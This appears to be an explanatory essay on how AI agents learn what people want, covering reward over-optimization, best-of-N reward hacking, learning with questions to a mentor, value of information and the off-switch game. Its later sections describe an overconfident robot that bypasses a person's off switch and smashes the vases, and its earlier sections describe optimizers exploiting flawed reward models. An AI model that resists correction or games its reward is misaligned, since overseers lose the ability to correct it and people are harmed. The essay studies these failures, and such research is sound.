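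Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on how many bits of information people must give a very capable agent in advance to make its reward safe. The bound is D/p, where p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For example, if anything below 0.5 on some scale is a catastrophe, and optimizing an arbitrary reward gives about 0.01 after an allowance for variation, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward must carry at least 2.3 million bits about what people want. That would take over two million yes/no answers, since each supplies at most one bit.

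The bound assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, so the problem is much like the table with a million entries. Marklund and colleagues also consider clusters of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the number would stay enormous. But they still assume that different clusters are independent, which excludes a rule like "wind never matters". The factor of a million also arises because people must specify the reward before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. A system that asks after it has worked out its options may need far fewer answers.

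### Measuring over-optimization

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton set the pattern for experiments. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its judgments, and optimized a language model against the proxies. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell. KL divergence measures how much the model's distribution of responses has changed. For a best-of-N agent, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, it is about log N − 1.

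Aouad and colleagues also asked how much data the proxy needs. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. This reward grew with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For error-free labels, the fit had an R² between 0.97 and 0.99.

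Their theory gives the gain as roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no more true reward and may reduce it, so data has to grow along with optimization. But increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%. If every answer were worth so little, asking more questions would be a poor way to keep up with a stronger optimizer. However, their theory covers comparisons chosen without knowing anything about the rewards or which responses will later be available, so it doesn't limit a system that asks about the few plans it is considering.

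Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied mathematics and coding problems, where a response is either right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. When N is small, average scores matter most, so a reward model that usually scores right answers higher will help. As N grows, the extreme scores come to determine the result, and if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of right answers, a wrong answer eventually scores highest.

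For normally distributed scores, they estimate that the wrong answers catch up at about

N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, they catch up at around 3,000 samples. If it is 1.5, they catch up at 7.

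Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each pair. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell in some settings but kept improving in others, so harm from optimization is common but not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two other possibilities, in which the true reward falls from the start or falls first and recovers later.

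None of these experiments counted how often hypotheses disagreed about the winning response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that a large N turns up atypical responses, which the reward model's training data covered poorly. Hypotheses probably disagree more often about such responses. The paper also cites an earlier finding that using several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Every hypothesis will overrate some of the same winning responses, so more search can lead to both more questions and more errors that asking would not catch.

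### Pessimism and limited search

An agent can avoid many disputed inputs by ranking each plan by its lowest score under any hypothesis. A disputed plan that scores badly under one hypothesis then loses to an ordinary plan, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it. In the example with 100 features, this pessimistic agent moves only in the 20 known directions and gains 4.5 instead of 2.

Pessimism thus more than doubles the gain there, but it gives up over half of what was possible. With a wider set of hypotheses it can give up everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people must guard against the worst behaviour that still raises the proxy, their best option is to switch the agent off immediately, for a gain of zero. Likewise, if the hypotheses include every possible table, some table rates any new plan as terrible. So pessimism is useful only when the plausible set is fairly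 small. (Some pessimistic agents hand difficult decisions to a mentor, which brings the questions back.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a less drastic arrangement, in which people regularly replace the proxy with one that includes the attributes they currently care about most. This reliably improves outcomes if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world only a little between updates. People would have to update the proxy more often for a faster agent, so here too the demands on them grow with the agent's abilities.

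Another approach is to search less. Taylor and colleagues included this among their eight problems as "mild optimization", in which a system stops once it has achieved its goal well enough. In the example of one disputed plan in 10,000, an agent that searches only 100 plans picks a disputed one about 1% of the time, which is still about ten disputed plans in a thousand decisions. The agent also gives up a good deal of quality. If the true values of ordinary plans are normally distributed and the agent can estimate them accurately, the best of 100 plans is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100,000 is 4.4 above it.

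Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited amount of optimization can beat doing nothing useful, even when the reward carries very little information. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof shows that a suitable reward and limit exist, but doesn't give a practical way to find them. Yano and colleagues estimate when to stop by splitting the scores seen so far into a high group and a low group, treating these as right and wrong answers, and applying the formula above. This improved accuracy and saved computation where more sampling was harmful, but didn't improve accuracy where more sampling helped. The method relies on right answers scoring higher on average, which is hard to check for a plan nobody has tried.

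### Turner's objection

Turner thinks the extreme form of the problem comes from a bad design, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor wants only a high score. Turner's analogy is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a boy who wants to work hard, or one who wants to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard. The two behave alike at first, but the second boy eventually notices that her crush on the gym teacher makes her overrate plans that involve spending time near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he looks for bigger flaws in her judgment, which the first boy has no reason to do.

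Turner points out that the same trouble arises when the goal is as simple as making diamonds or petting dogs, so the complexity of human values can't be the cause. It also arises without a separate actor, when an agent searches all possible plans for the highest score. The optimizer's curse is mild for a person choosing between three research projects, who might misjudge one because of a bad mood, because there are few options and nobody is trying to exploit the errors.

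This is a good objection to modeling every capable agent as a search over all possible plans. An agent that produces a handful of sensible plans from what it has learned to value would meet far fewer disputed inputs than one that samples 100,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score. The objection is weaker against best-of-N, which does select whatever a grader scores highly.

It also leaves the original ambiguity in place. The boy who wants to work hard must have learned what hard work is, and his lessons at school may fit several ideas of it that disagree about what counts as hard work in an office or a laboratory. He can reach a case where those ideas conflict just by doing something new, without searching for flaws in anyone's judgment. As Marklund and colleagues observe, the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do, and examples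 from people are least likely to cover those.

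## How many questions a learner must ask to avoid every serious mistake

An agent that keeps doing new things will keep meeting inputs on which its hypotheses disagree, so it matters whether it can ever stop asking questions. With some sets of hypotheses it can stop after a few dozen, but with others it needs more answers than anyone could give, even when the rule it has to learn is very simple.

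### Simple rules that take many questions

Under the KWIK rule, a learner may decline to answer but must never answer wrongly. Li and colleagues show that with a finite list of hypotheses and error-free replies, the number of questions it needs is at most one less than the number of hypotheses. In their example of a bar, one patron is a troublemaker and another is a peacemaker. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the learner needs at most 379 questions. A learner that only memorized what happened with each group of patrons might have to ask about all 1,048,576 possible groups.

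For rewards that are weighted sums, the limit on questions is the number of features, as in the earlier example with 100 of them. Noisy replies require many more questions. Suppose a person approves a plan only some of the time, and the learner must estimate how often, to within five percentage points and with 99% confidence. Li and colleagues' formula gives about 1,060 questions about that one plan. For a noisy linear reward, their limit grows as d³/ε⁴, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. With 100 features and an error of 0.1, that is ten billion questions before constants and logarithms, though the figure comes from the analysis of one algorithm and others may need far fewer.

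A *conjunction*, a rule of the form "yes if A, B and C all hold", looks no harder than a weighted sum. Suppose a person approves a plan only if it meets certain conditions, and the learner has a list of 20 conditions but doesn't know which of them count. A learner that may make mistakes can start by assuming that all 20 do, and reject every plan that falls short. It then errs only by rejecting a good plan. When someone points this out, the learner can cross off every condition that the plan failed, since the person approved the plan without them. Each mistake removes at least one condition, so there can be at most 20 mistakes. (Li and colleagues give a limit of n + 1 for n conditions.)

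A KWIK learner isn't allowed to guess "no". Suppose it sees a series of plans that each meet a different set of exactly ten of the 20 conditions, and the person rejects every one. The ten conditions that the next plan meets could be exactly the ones that count, because each earlier plan failed at least one of them. All 20 could also count, and then the person would reject this plan too. So the learner has to ask about each new set, and there are 184,756 ways to meet ten conditions out of 20. Li and colleagues give a lower bound for conjunctions that grows as 2^(n/2), where n is the number of conditions, and the number of questions in this example grows faster than that.

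The learner that guessed made 20 mistakes, all of which were turning down good plans. If turning down a plan does no harm, none of these mistakes was serious, and the KWIK count greatly exaggerates how much help the learner needed. But somebody had to tell it each time it had refused wrongly. Refusing also isn't always safe, since a self-driving car on a motorway can't safely stop steering.

For some rules, a learner that guesses makes only one mistake, but that mistake is the serious one. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) gives an example in which exactly one of the 2^n possible inputs has the label "yes". A learner that says "no" until it is wrong will make one mistake and then know the rule. A KWIK learner may have to ask 2^n − 1 times, which is 1,048,575 times for 20-bit inputs. But if "yes" means that a plan would cause a catastrophe,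 the guessing learner causes the catastrophe when it makes its one mistake.

Sayedi and colleagues also work out, for the general case, how many questions a learner saves if it may make a few mistakes. Their learner starts with N hypotheses. When these disagree, it asks only if the minority has at least √N members, and otherwise it predicts the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than √N hypotheses remain, and the learner follows the KWIK rule from then on. With 2^20 hypotheses, a refined version of this method needs about 1,450 questions instead of a million. A learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) questions, which is 128 for three mistakes. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives an optimal algorithm for trading mistakes against questions and extends it to infinite sets of hypotheses.

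All these counts assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) dropped that assumption in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* and found that learning can then be "substantially slower", even on simple problems. The linear reward shows how small errors can add up. Suppose the true reward differs from a weighted sum by up to 0.1 on any outcome, and the learner asks about each of the 100 features separately. Each inferred weight may be off by 0.1, so the estimate for an outcome with all 100 features may be off by 10. A hundred questions were enough when the reward was exactly linear, but here the learner still can't answer safely after asking them.

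### Inputs from a fixed source

KWIK learning lets an adversary choose the inputs, which is why it can require so many questions. Random inputs often require far fewer. Suppose a drug is safe up to some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and a person can say whether a given dose is too much. The learner knows the answer for any dose below the largest one the person has approved or above the smallest one the person has rejected, so it needs to ask only about doses in between. If doses arrive at random and the true limit is 0.5, the learner asks on average about 27 questions in a million cases and never makes a mistake.

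Now suppose each dose is safe but slightly larger than the last approved one. Then every dose is disputed, and the learner asks a million times. An agent that earned more reward for larger doses might well produce that sequence.

In 2007 Steve Hanneke introduced the *disagreement coefficient* to describe the favourable case. Take all the hypotheses that differ from the intended one, h*, on at most a share r of inputs, and call this set B(h*, r). Then find the share of inputs on which at least two members of the set disagree, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the highest value this ratio can reach:

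θ = sup over r > 0 of P(some members of B(h*, r) disagree) / r

In the drug example, the hypotheses within r of the truth put the limit at most r too high or too low. They disagree about a range of doses 2r wide, so θ is 2. A small θ means that disputed inputs become rare as the remaining hypotheses get closer to the intended one.

*Linear separators* are hypotheses that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, like the lines Taylor drew between pluses and minuses. If the boundary passes through the origin and inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction, θ is 2 for two features and about 2.5 times the square root of the number of features when there are many. With 100 features, θ is about 25, so the remaining hypotheses may disagree about a quarter of inputs even when each is right about at least 99% of them.

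That still saves many questions. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a learner that asks only about disputed inputs needs about θ times the number of features, here 2,500 questions, to halve its largest possible error. Halving the error twenty times brings it below one in a million and takes 50,000 questions. A learner that asked about every input it saw would need around 100 million to reach the same error.

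But the result depends on the boundary passing through the middle of the inputs. If the boundary can lie anywhere, and every label so far has been "no", a flat boundary can always separate an input in a new direction from all the labelled ones. Some consistent hypothesis then labels the new input "yes" and all the earlier ones "no", so every new input is disputed and θ is infinite. The learner is again looking for a rare exception, as it was when one input in a million had the label "yes".

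The definition also uses the same source of inputs to measure how close a hypothesis is to the intended one and how often hypotheses disagree, so both measures change if the source changes. An agent whose plans mostly fall in the disputed quarter will have to ask about most of them, even if θ was small for random inputs. The disguised tanks that Taylor and colleagues imagined would invalidate the guarantee in the same way.

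### A mentor and the risk of catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead allows the agent to make almost harmless mistakes. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks its mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

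Small risks lower the product much more than they would lower an average. An agent with a payoff of 0.9999 at each of 10,000 steps has a nearly perfect average, but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's. They want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. The agent never sees the payoffs because, in real life, people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

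To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. If x and x′ are similar inputs, then doing at x what the mentor would do at x′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do at x. The difference in payoff is at most L times the distance between them:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the payoff, π is the mentor's policy and L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a later paper by the same group, gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would hold only if the representation of X-rays placed those two spots far apart. Plaut and colleagues prove that the problem is unsolvable if they simply drop local generalization,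 even with random inputs and a fairly simple set of possible policies.

Local generalization alone is not enough. The paper's first theorem is that worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

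The proof divides the inputs into sections and tosses a coin to decide which of two actions is right in each one. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, so the payoffs change gradually enough to satisfy local generalization. But the agent can't infer the right action in one section from the right action in another. Suppose L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. With 2,000 sections, at least half get no question. About 500,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrong on about half of them. The average wrong guess has a 1 in 8,000 risk of catastrophe, so with 250,000 wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is less than one in a trillion.

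This construction works only if the number of sections is neither too high nor too low. If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong guess would do so little damage that an agent that always guessed wrong would still have about a 78% chance of surviving. If there were only a few hundred, the agent could ask about all of them. The theorem describes the limit as T grows, and an agent that asks many questions does better in a run of fixed length than in the limit. With 100,000 questions in a million steps, the same construction with 200,000 sections gives roughly a one in four chance of catastrophe.

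The mentor in this proof could be following any of 2^2000 policies, one for each way the coins might fall. This is the million-entry table again, with neighbouring inputs grouped into sections. A mentor with any consistent idea of what is safe would be far more predictable.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

The second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that isn't too rich. One way to measure this is the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when someone reveals the right answer after every step. If this is finite, the inputs can follow any pattern. Another measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the policies can label in every possible combination. If only the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires that the inputs never concentrate too heavily in any small region.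 The drug example has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so the theorem covers random doses but not ones that creep upwards. (Plaut and colleagues show that some sets like this are manageable even against an adversary, but leave the general question open.)

Under either assumption, the algorithm drives both the regret and the share of questions to zero. It first replaces the possibly infinite set of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and gives each policy on the list the same weight.

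At each step, the agent asks the mentor with a fixed probability, whatever the input is. After asking, it lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor. If it doesn't ask, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights, then searches its records for the most similar input on which the mentor took the action that policy recommends. If the two inputs are close enough, the agent takes that action. If not, it asks, does what the mentor does and adds the input to its records.

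The weights keep the number of wrong actions low, and the similarity check makes each of them nearly harmless. If the agent takes an action that the mentor would not take now but did take on an input 0.0001 away, local generalization limits the added risk of catastrophe to at most 0.0001 × L. The agent only has to be sure that its action is almost as safe as the mentor's, whereas a KWIK learner has to be sure what the mentor would do.

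The questions become rarer very slowly. If each input has n dimensions, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that allows about 100,000 questions when n is 1, 720,000 when n is 10 and 966,000 when n is 100. The bound falls to one question per ten steps after a million steps when n is 1, but only after 10^42 steps when n is 10.

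The bound on the regret also shrinks slowly, as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms again, it is about 0.01 after a million steps when n is 1, but 0.52 when n is 10. So with ten dimensions, the agent could ask on most steps and the theorem would still not rule out a high risk of catastrophe. The omitted factors can make this worse. For example, the question bound includes the greatest distance between any two inputs, raised to the power n. If that distance is 2 and n is 10, this factor is 1,024, and the bound no longer limits the number of questions over a million steps.

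These upper bounds don't prove that an agent needs so many questions. The algorithm would ask this often with the recommended settings, because its random questions alone account for the figures above. But a method designed for a particular set of policies may need far fewer. For random doses of the drug, where n is 1, the bound allows 100,000 questions, while a learner that asks only about disputed doses needs about 27 and makes no mistakes.

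A finite Littlestone dimension doesn't guarantee few questions either. The rules with 20 conditions meet this requirement, since their Littlestone dimension is at most 20. But if each plan is described by 20 yes/no answers, any two different plans are at least 1 apart, which is always more than the algorithm's threshold. The algorithm therefore treats every new plan as unfamiliar, and its questions become rare only once plans start to repeat.

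### Environments where the agent can get stuck

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor on the same series of inputs, so an agent can compare well even after steering itself into a situation where the mentor could do little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates the danger with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no outside help can't tell which is which, and trying one to find out may leave it with low reward forever.

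The later paper compares the total reward from two separate runs with the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. It proves that the difference in reward and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, the number of steps. In the proof, the catastrophe is a departure from the mentor's path. If the total chance of departing is small, the agent's expected loss of reward is at most about that chance times T. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe therefore also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of situations, so the agent could ask about every one given enough time.

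The new algorithm also asks fewer questions. Its bound on their number grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which for a million steps allows about 32,000 questions when n is 1, 534,000 when n is 10 and 934,000 when n is 100. This is a real improvement in one dimension but makes little difference in a hundred. However, the bound on the risk of catastrophe falls slightly more slowly.

The paper calls its bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and attributes this to the many questions needed to cover a space with many dimensions. An earlier regret bound for agents that can recover from any error has the same exponent, so the near-linear growth seems to come from the number of dimensions rather than from the risk of errors the agent can't recover from. The paper suggests that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could help a lot, because it would no longer have to cover the whole space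 by asking.

The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which nobody knows how to do for realistic inputs. Because it never sees payoffs, it can't tell whether the wrong action in an unfamiliar situation would be a disaster or any action would do, so it asks in both cases.

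## Value of information: asking only when the answer could change the choice

An agent that can estimate payoffs can distinguish cases where any action would do from cases where a wrong action would be a disaster. In the first, the mentor's answer can't improve the agent's choice, so there is no point in asking. In the second, the answer may be very valuable. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate this value in the 1960s.

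### What an answer is worth

In a 1966 paper, Howard objected that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). If losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information by Shannon's measure. Howard wanted a measure that included the consequences, so he asked how much a decision maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity.

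Let P(h) be the posterior weight of hypothesis h, and U(a, h) the value of action a if h is true. Without a clairvoyant, the agent must pick one action to cover all the hypotheses. With one, it can pick the best action for whichever hypothesis is true. The difference is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = Σ_h P(h) · max_a U(a, h) − max_a Σ_h P(h) · U(a, h)

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, calculate the same number from what they call opportunity loss. For each hypothesis, they take the value of the best action and subtract the value of the action the agent would choose without asking. The average of these losses is the EVPI.

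A person's answer usually reveals less than a clairvoyant would. If y stands for the possible answers to a question q, the value of information is

VOI(q) = Σ_y P(y) · max_a E[U(a, h) | y] − max_a E[U(a, h)]

The expected value of an answer is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. It is also never more than the EVPI, so an agent should not give up more than the EVPI in total for any number of answers.

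Asking has no value if one action a* is best under every hypothesis. In that case, max_a U(a, h) = U(a*, h) for each h, so both terms of the EVPI equal Σ_h P(h) · U(a*, h). The EVPI is therefore zero, however much the hypotheses disagree about how good a* is.

### A robot and some vases

A robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The slow route earns 8. The fast route earns 10 if the owner doesn't care about the vases standing on it, but loses 100 if the owner does. With a 10% chance that the vases matter, the fast route is worth −1 on average, so the robot would take the slow one and earn 8. If it could first get a reliable answer, it would earn 10 nine times out of ten and 8 otherwise, an average of 9.8, so the answer is worth 1.8.

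| Chance that vases matter | Choice without asking | Value of a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | slow | 1.0 |
| 10% | slow | 1.8 |
| 1 in 55 | either | 1.96 |
| 0.1% | fast | 0.11 |

The answer is worth most when the two routes look equally good, which happens when the robot sees a 1 in 55 chance that vases matter and so is about 98% sure that they don't. At 50% it is far less sure, but the answer is worth only half as much, because the slow route is already a good choice. If there are no vases on the fast route, that route earns 10 under both hypotheses, and the answer is worth nothing.

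An answer loses value quickly as it becomes less reliable. When the chance that vases matter is 10%, a perfectly reliable answer is worth 1.8, but one from an owner who is right 90% of the time is worth only 0.54. If the owner is right 80% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because the fast route would still be too risky even after the owner said that vases don't matter. When the chance that vases matter is 0.1%, even an answer that is right 90% of the time is worth nothing. If the owner said that vases did matter, the chance would rise only to 0.9%, and the robot would still take the fast route.

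The robot should ask when the value of the answer exceeds the utility lost by asking. If asking loses 0.5 units of utility and the answer is reliable, the robot should ask when the chance that vases matter is between about 0.5% and 75%. An answer it can reuse is worth more, so at a 0.1% chance, the question is worth asking for five trips but not for one.

### What the rule saves

The rule helps even with the table of a million entries, where the hypotheses split evenly on every unlabelled input. If the agent has 1,000 new plans and needs one that a person approves, it can ask about them one at a time and stop at the first "yes", which takes two questions on average. The hypotheses still disagree about the other 998 or so plans, but if all approved plans are equally good, no answer about them can improve the choice. The next 1,000 plans will take another two questions on average, because the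 table doesn't generalise. If people approved only one plan in 1,000, the agent would need more than 600 questions on average before finding one or running out of plans.

A strong optimizer benefits less from asking only when the answer could change its choice. In the earlier example, an agent searched 100,000 plans and ranked a disputed one first. If the answer ruled out that plan, the agent would choose a different one, so the question is decision-relevant.

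Higher stakes also make more questions worth asking. If all the robot's payoffs were 1,000 times larger and asking still reduced its payoff by 0.5, it would ask about the vases even if the chance that they mattered was five in a million. An agent running a power grid may therefore have reason to ask about far-fetched hypotheses that a household robot could ignore.

Capability can also reduce the need to ask, because a better planner may find a plan that is acceptable under every hypothesis. If the robot finds a third route that avoids the vases and earns 9.9, no answer about vases is worth more than 0.1. In general, an answer is worth at most the largest gain a disputed plan could offer over the best undisputed one. Whether capable agents ask more or less under this rule depends on how often such alternatives exist.

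### Sorting hypotheses by the action they recommend

With many hypotheses and many possible questions, the agent also has to choose what to ask. Suppose it has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about what the owner wants. The fast route is better under 999 of them, and the slow route is better under the other one. The agent can ask whether any particular hypothesis is true. If its only goal is to find the true hypothesis, all the questions are equally good, and it will need about 500 on average. But to choose the right route, it only needs to ask whether the slow-route hypothesis is true.

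*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) uses an example of this form to show how badly a standard method, generalized binary search, can do. That method asks the question that would eliminate the most probability on average. The paper's alternative, EC², sorts the hypotheses into classes by the action that is best under each. It then draws a line between every two hypotheses in different classes, weighted by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. EC² asks the question that would cut the most weight on average, and stops when no lines remain, because the same action is then best under all the surviving hypotheses.

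In the example, 999 lines connect the odd one out to the other hypotheses. Asking about the odd one out cuts all of them whatever the answer, while any other question cuts about two on average.

Golovin and colleagues prove that EC² asks, on average, at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where p_min is the smallest starting weight of any hypothesis. For a million equally likely hypotheses, that factor is about 29. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

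Sorting hypotheses into separate classes can still lead to unnecessary questions, because several actions may suit the same hypothesis. Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, therefore let the classes overlap. Each action's *decision region* contains all the hypotheses under which that action would succeed. The learner stops asking as soon as one region contains every remaining hypothesis.

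One of their applications is a robot hand that has to press a button without knowing exactly where it is. Suppose the button is at one of 64 positions in a row and the hand covers any 16 neighbouring positions. Once the answers have narrowed the button down to positions 9 to 24, one press is sure to hit it. A method that divided the row into four fixed blocks of 16 would still ask whether the button was in the first block or the second.

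When regions overlap, lines between pairs are not enough. Suppose there are three hypotheses, A, B and C, and three actions, one that suits A and B, one that suits B and C, and one that suits A and C. Every pair shares an action, but no action suits all three. Javdani and colleagues propose Hyperedge Cutting, which links larger sets of hypotheses that no single action suits. Its guarantee replaces the 2 in the EC² factor with k, the size of these sets. This size is at most one more than the largest number of actions that suit any one hypothesis, and in the example it is 3. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 42 for k = 3 and 277 for k = 20. The computation also becomes much harder as k grows.

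Decision regions can also allow for actions that are good enough. Suppose an action counts as a success if it scores within 2 points of the best one. The slow route then succeeds under both vase hypotheses, so the robot doesn't need to ask.

Neither method stops while any surviving hypothesis, however improbable, requires a different action. If only the best route counts as a success, the robot would ask about the vases even if the chance that the answer would change its route were one in a billion, although the answer would be worth almost nothing. The guarantees also compare each method with the best strategy for the same problem, and even that strategy may need a huge number of questions. For the table of a million entries, p_min is so small that the EC² factor is about 1.45 million, more than the number of entries.

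Golovin and colleagues handle noisy replies by treating every possible full set of replies as a separate hypothesis, and stopping when the remaining replies couldn't change the decision. The learner then makes the same decision as if it had asked everything, but that decision can still be wrong, because the probability of error may stay above zero even after every test (*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, 2016).

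### Questions that pay off only together

Howard's 1966 paper contains a case in which two pieces of information are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A company is bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Learning the cost is worth 1/96 to the company and learning the rival bid is worth 27/96, but learning both is worth 29/96.

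The gap is small there, but Golovin and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which it is very large. In one of them, retold as a story, a person wants one of 1,024 boxes and answers a robot's questions by lighting a green or a red lamp. The robot doesn't know which colour means yes. It could identify the box by asking one question that reveals what the colours mean and ten about the binary digits of the box's number. But any one of these eleven answers alone leaves every box with a 1 in 1,024 chance. The robot can also hold up a single box, and the person will nod or shake their head.

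If the right box is worth 100, each of the eleven lamp questions has a one-step value of zero, while holding up a box has a one-step value of about 0.1. So a robot that looks only one question ahead holds up box after box and needs about 500 tries on average. If each question subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, the robot asks nothing and picks a box at random, even though the eleven lamp questions would subtract only 5.5 in total and always find the right box.

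EC² avoids this problem because it counts the lines between hypotheses instead of the immediate gain. Each box corresponds to two hypotheses, one for each meaning of the green lamp. Learning what the green lamp means eliminates half the hypotheses and cuts three quarters of the lines, even though it doesn't make any box more likely.

Golovin and colleagues also tested several methods on a more realistic task, identifying which of four economic theories describes how a person chooses between gambles. With simulated, noisy choices, picking questions by their one-step value did significantly worse than picking them at random. A fast approximation of EC² did best when the theories had fixed parameters, but maximizing information gain did slightly better when the parameters could vary.

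Another solution is to plan several questions ahead. In 2002 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier treated the whole series of questions as one planning problem. A question can then be worth asking because it makes later answers useful. This takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 possible questions, there are nearly a billion ways to ask three in a row, before counting the different answers. Planning is harder still when the agent also acts over many steps.

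### A confident agent and its off switch

All these values depend on what the agent already believes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, explore the consequences when the question is whether a person should switch the agent off. A robot is considering an action that has value U for a person, but it isn't certain what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a rational person lets it continue when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

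Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the EVPI for a choice between acting and doing nothing. As long as the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, Δ is above zero, and the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

That reason to wait weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, waiting gains 0.083. If the standard deviation is 0.25 instead, waiting gains less than two millionths, which even a slight delay would outweigh. The robot's calculation is the same whether or not its confidence is justified.

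Human error gives a confident robot a reason not to wait. Suppose the robot's only options are the fast route and switching itself off, and the person makes the wrong decision 1% of the time. If vases don't matter, the robot loses 0.1 on average by waiting, because the person sometimes stops it for no reason. If they do matter, it gains 99 by waiting. The robot should therefore wait only if it puts the chance that vases matter above about 0.1%. If it has wrongly settled on 0.01%, it will bypass the person and take the fast route, smashing the vases.

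Sometimes an agent is right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and point out that it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow U. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the person overrode it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

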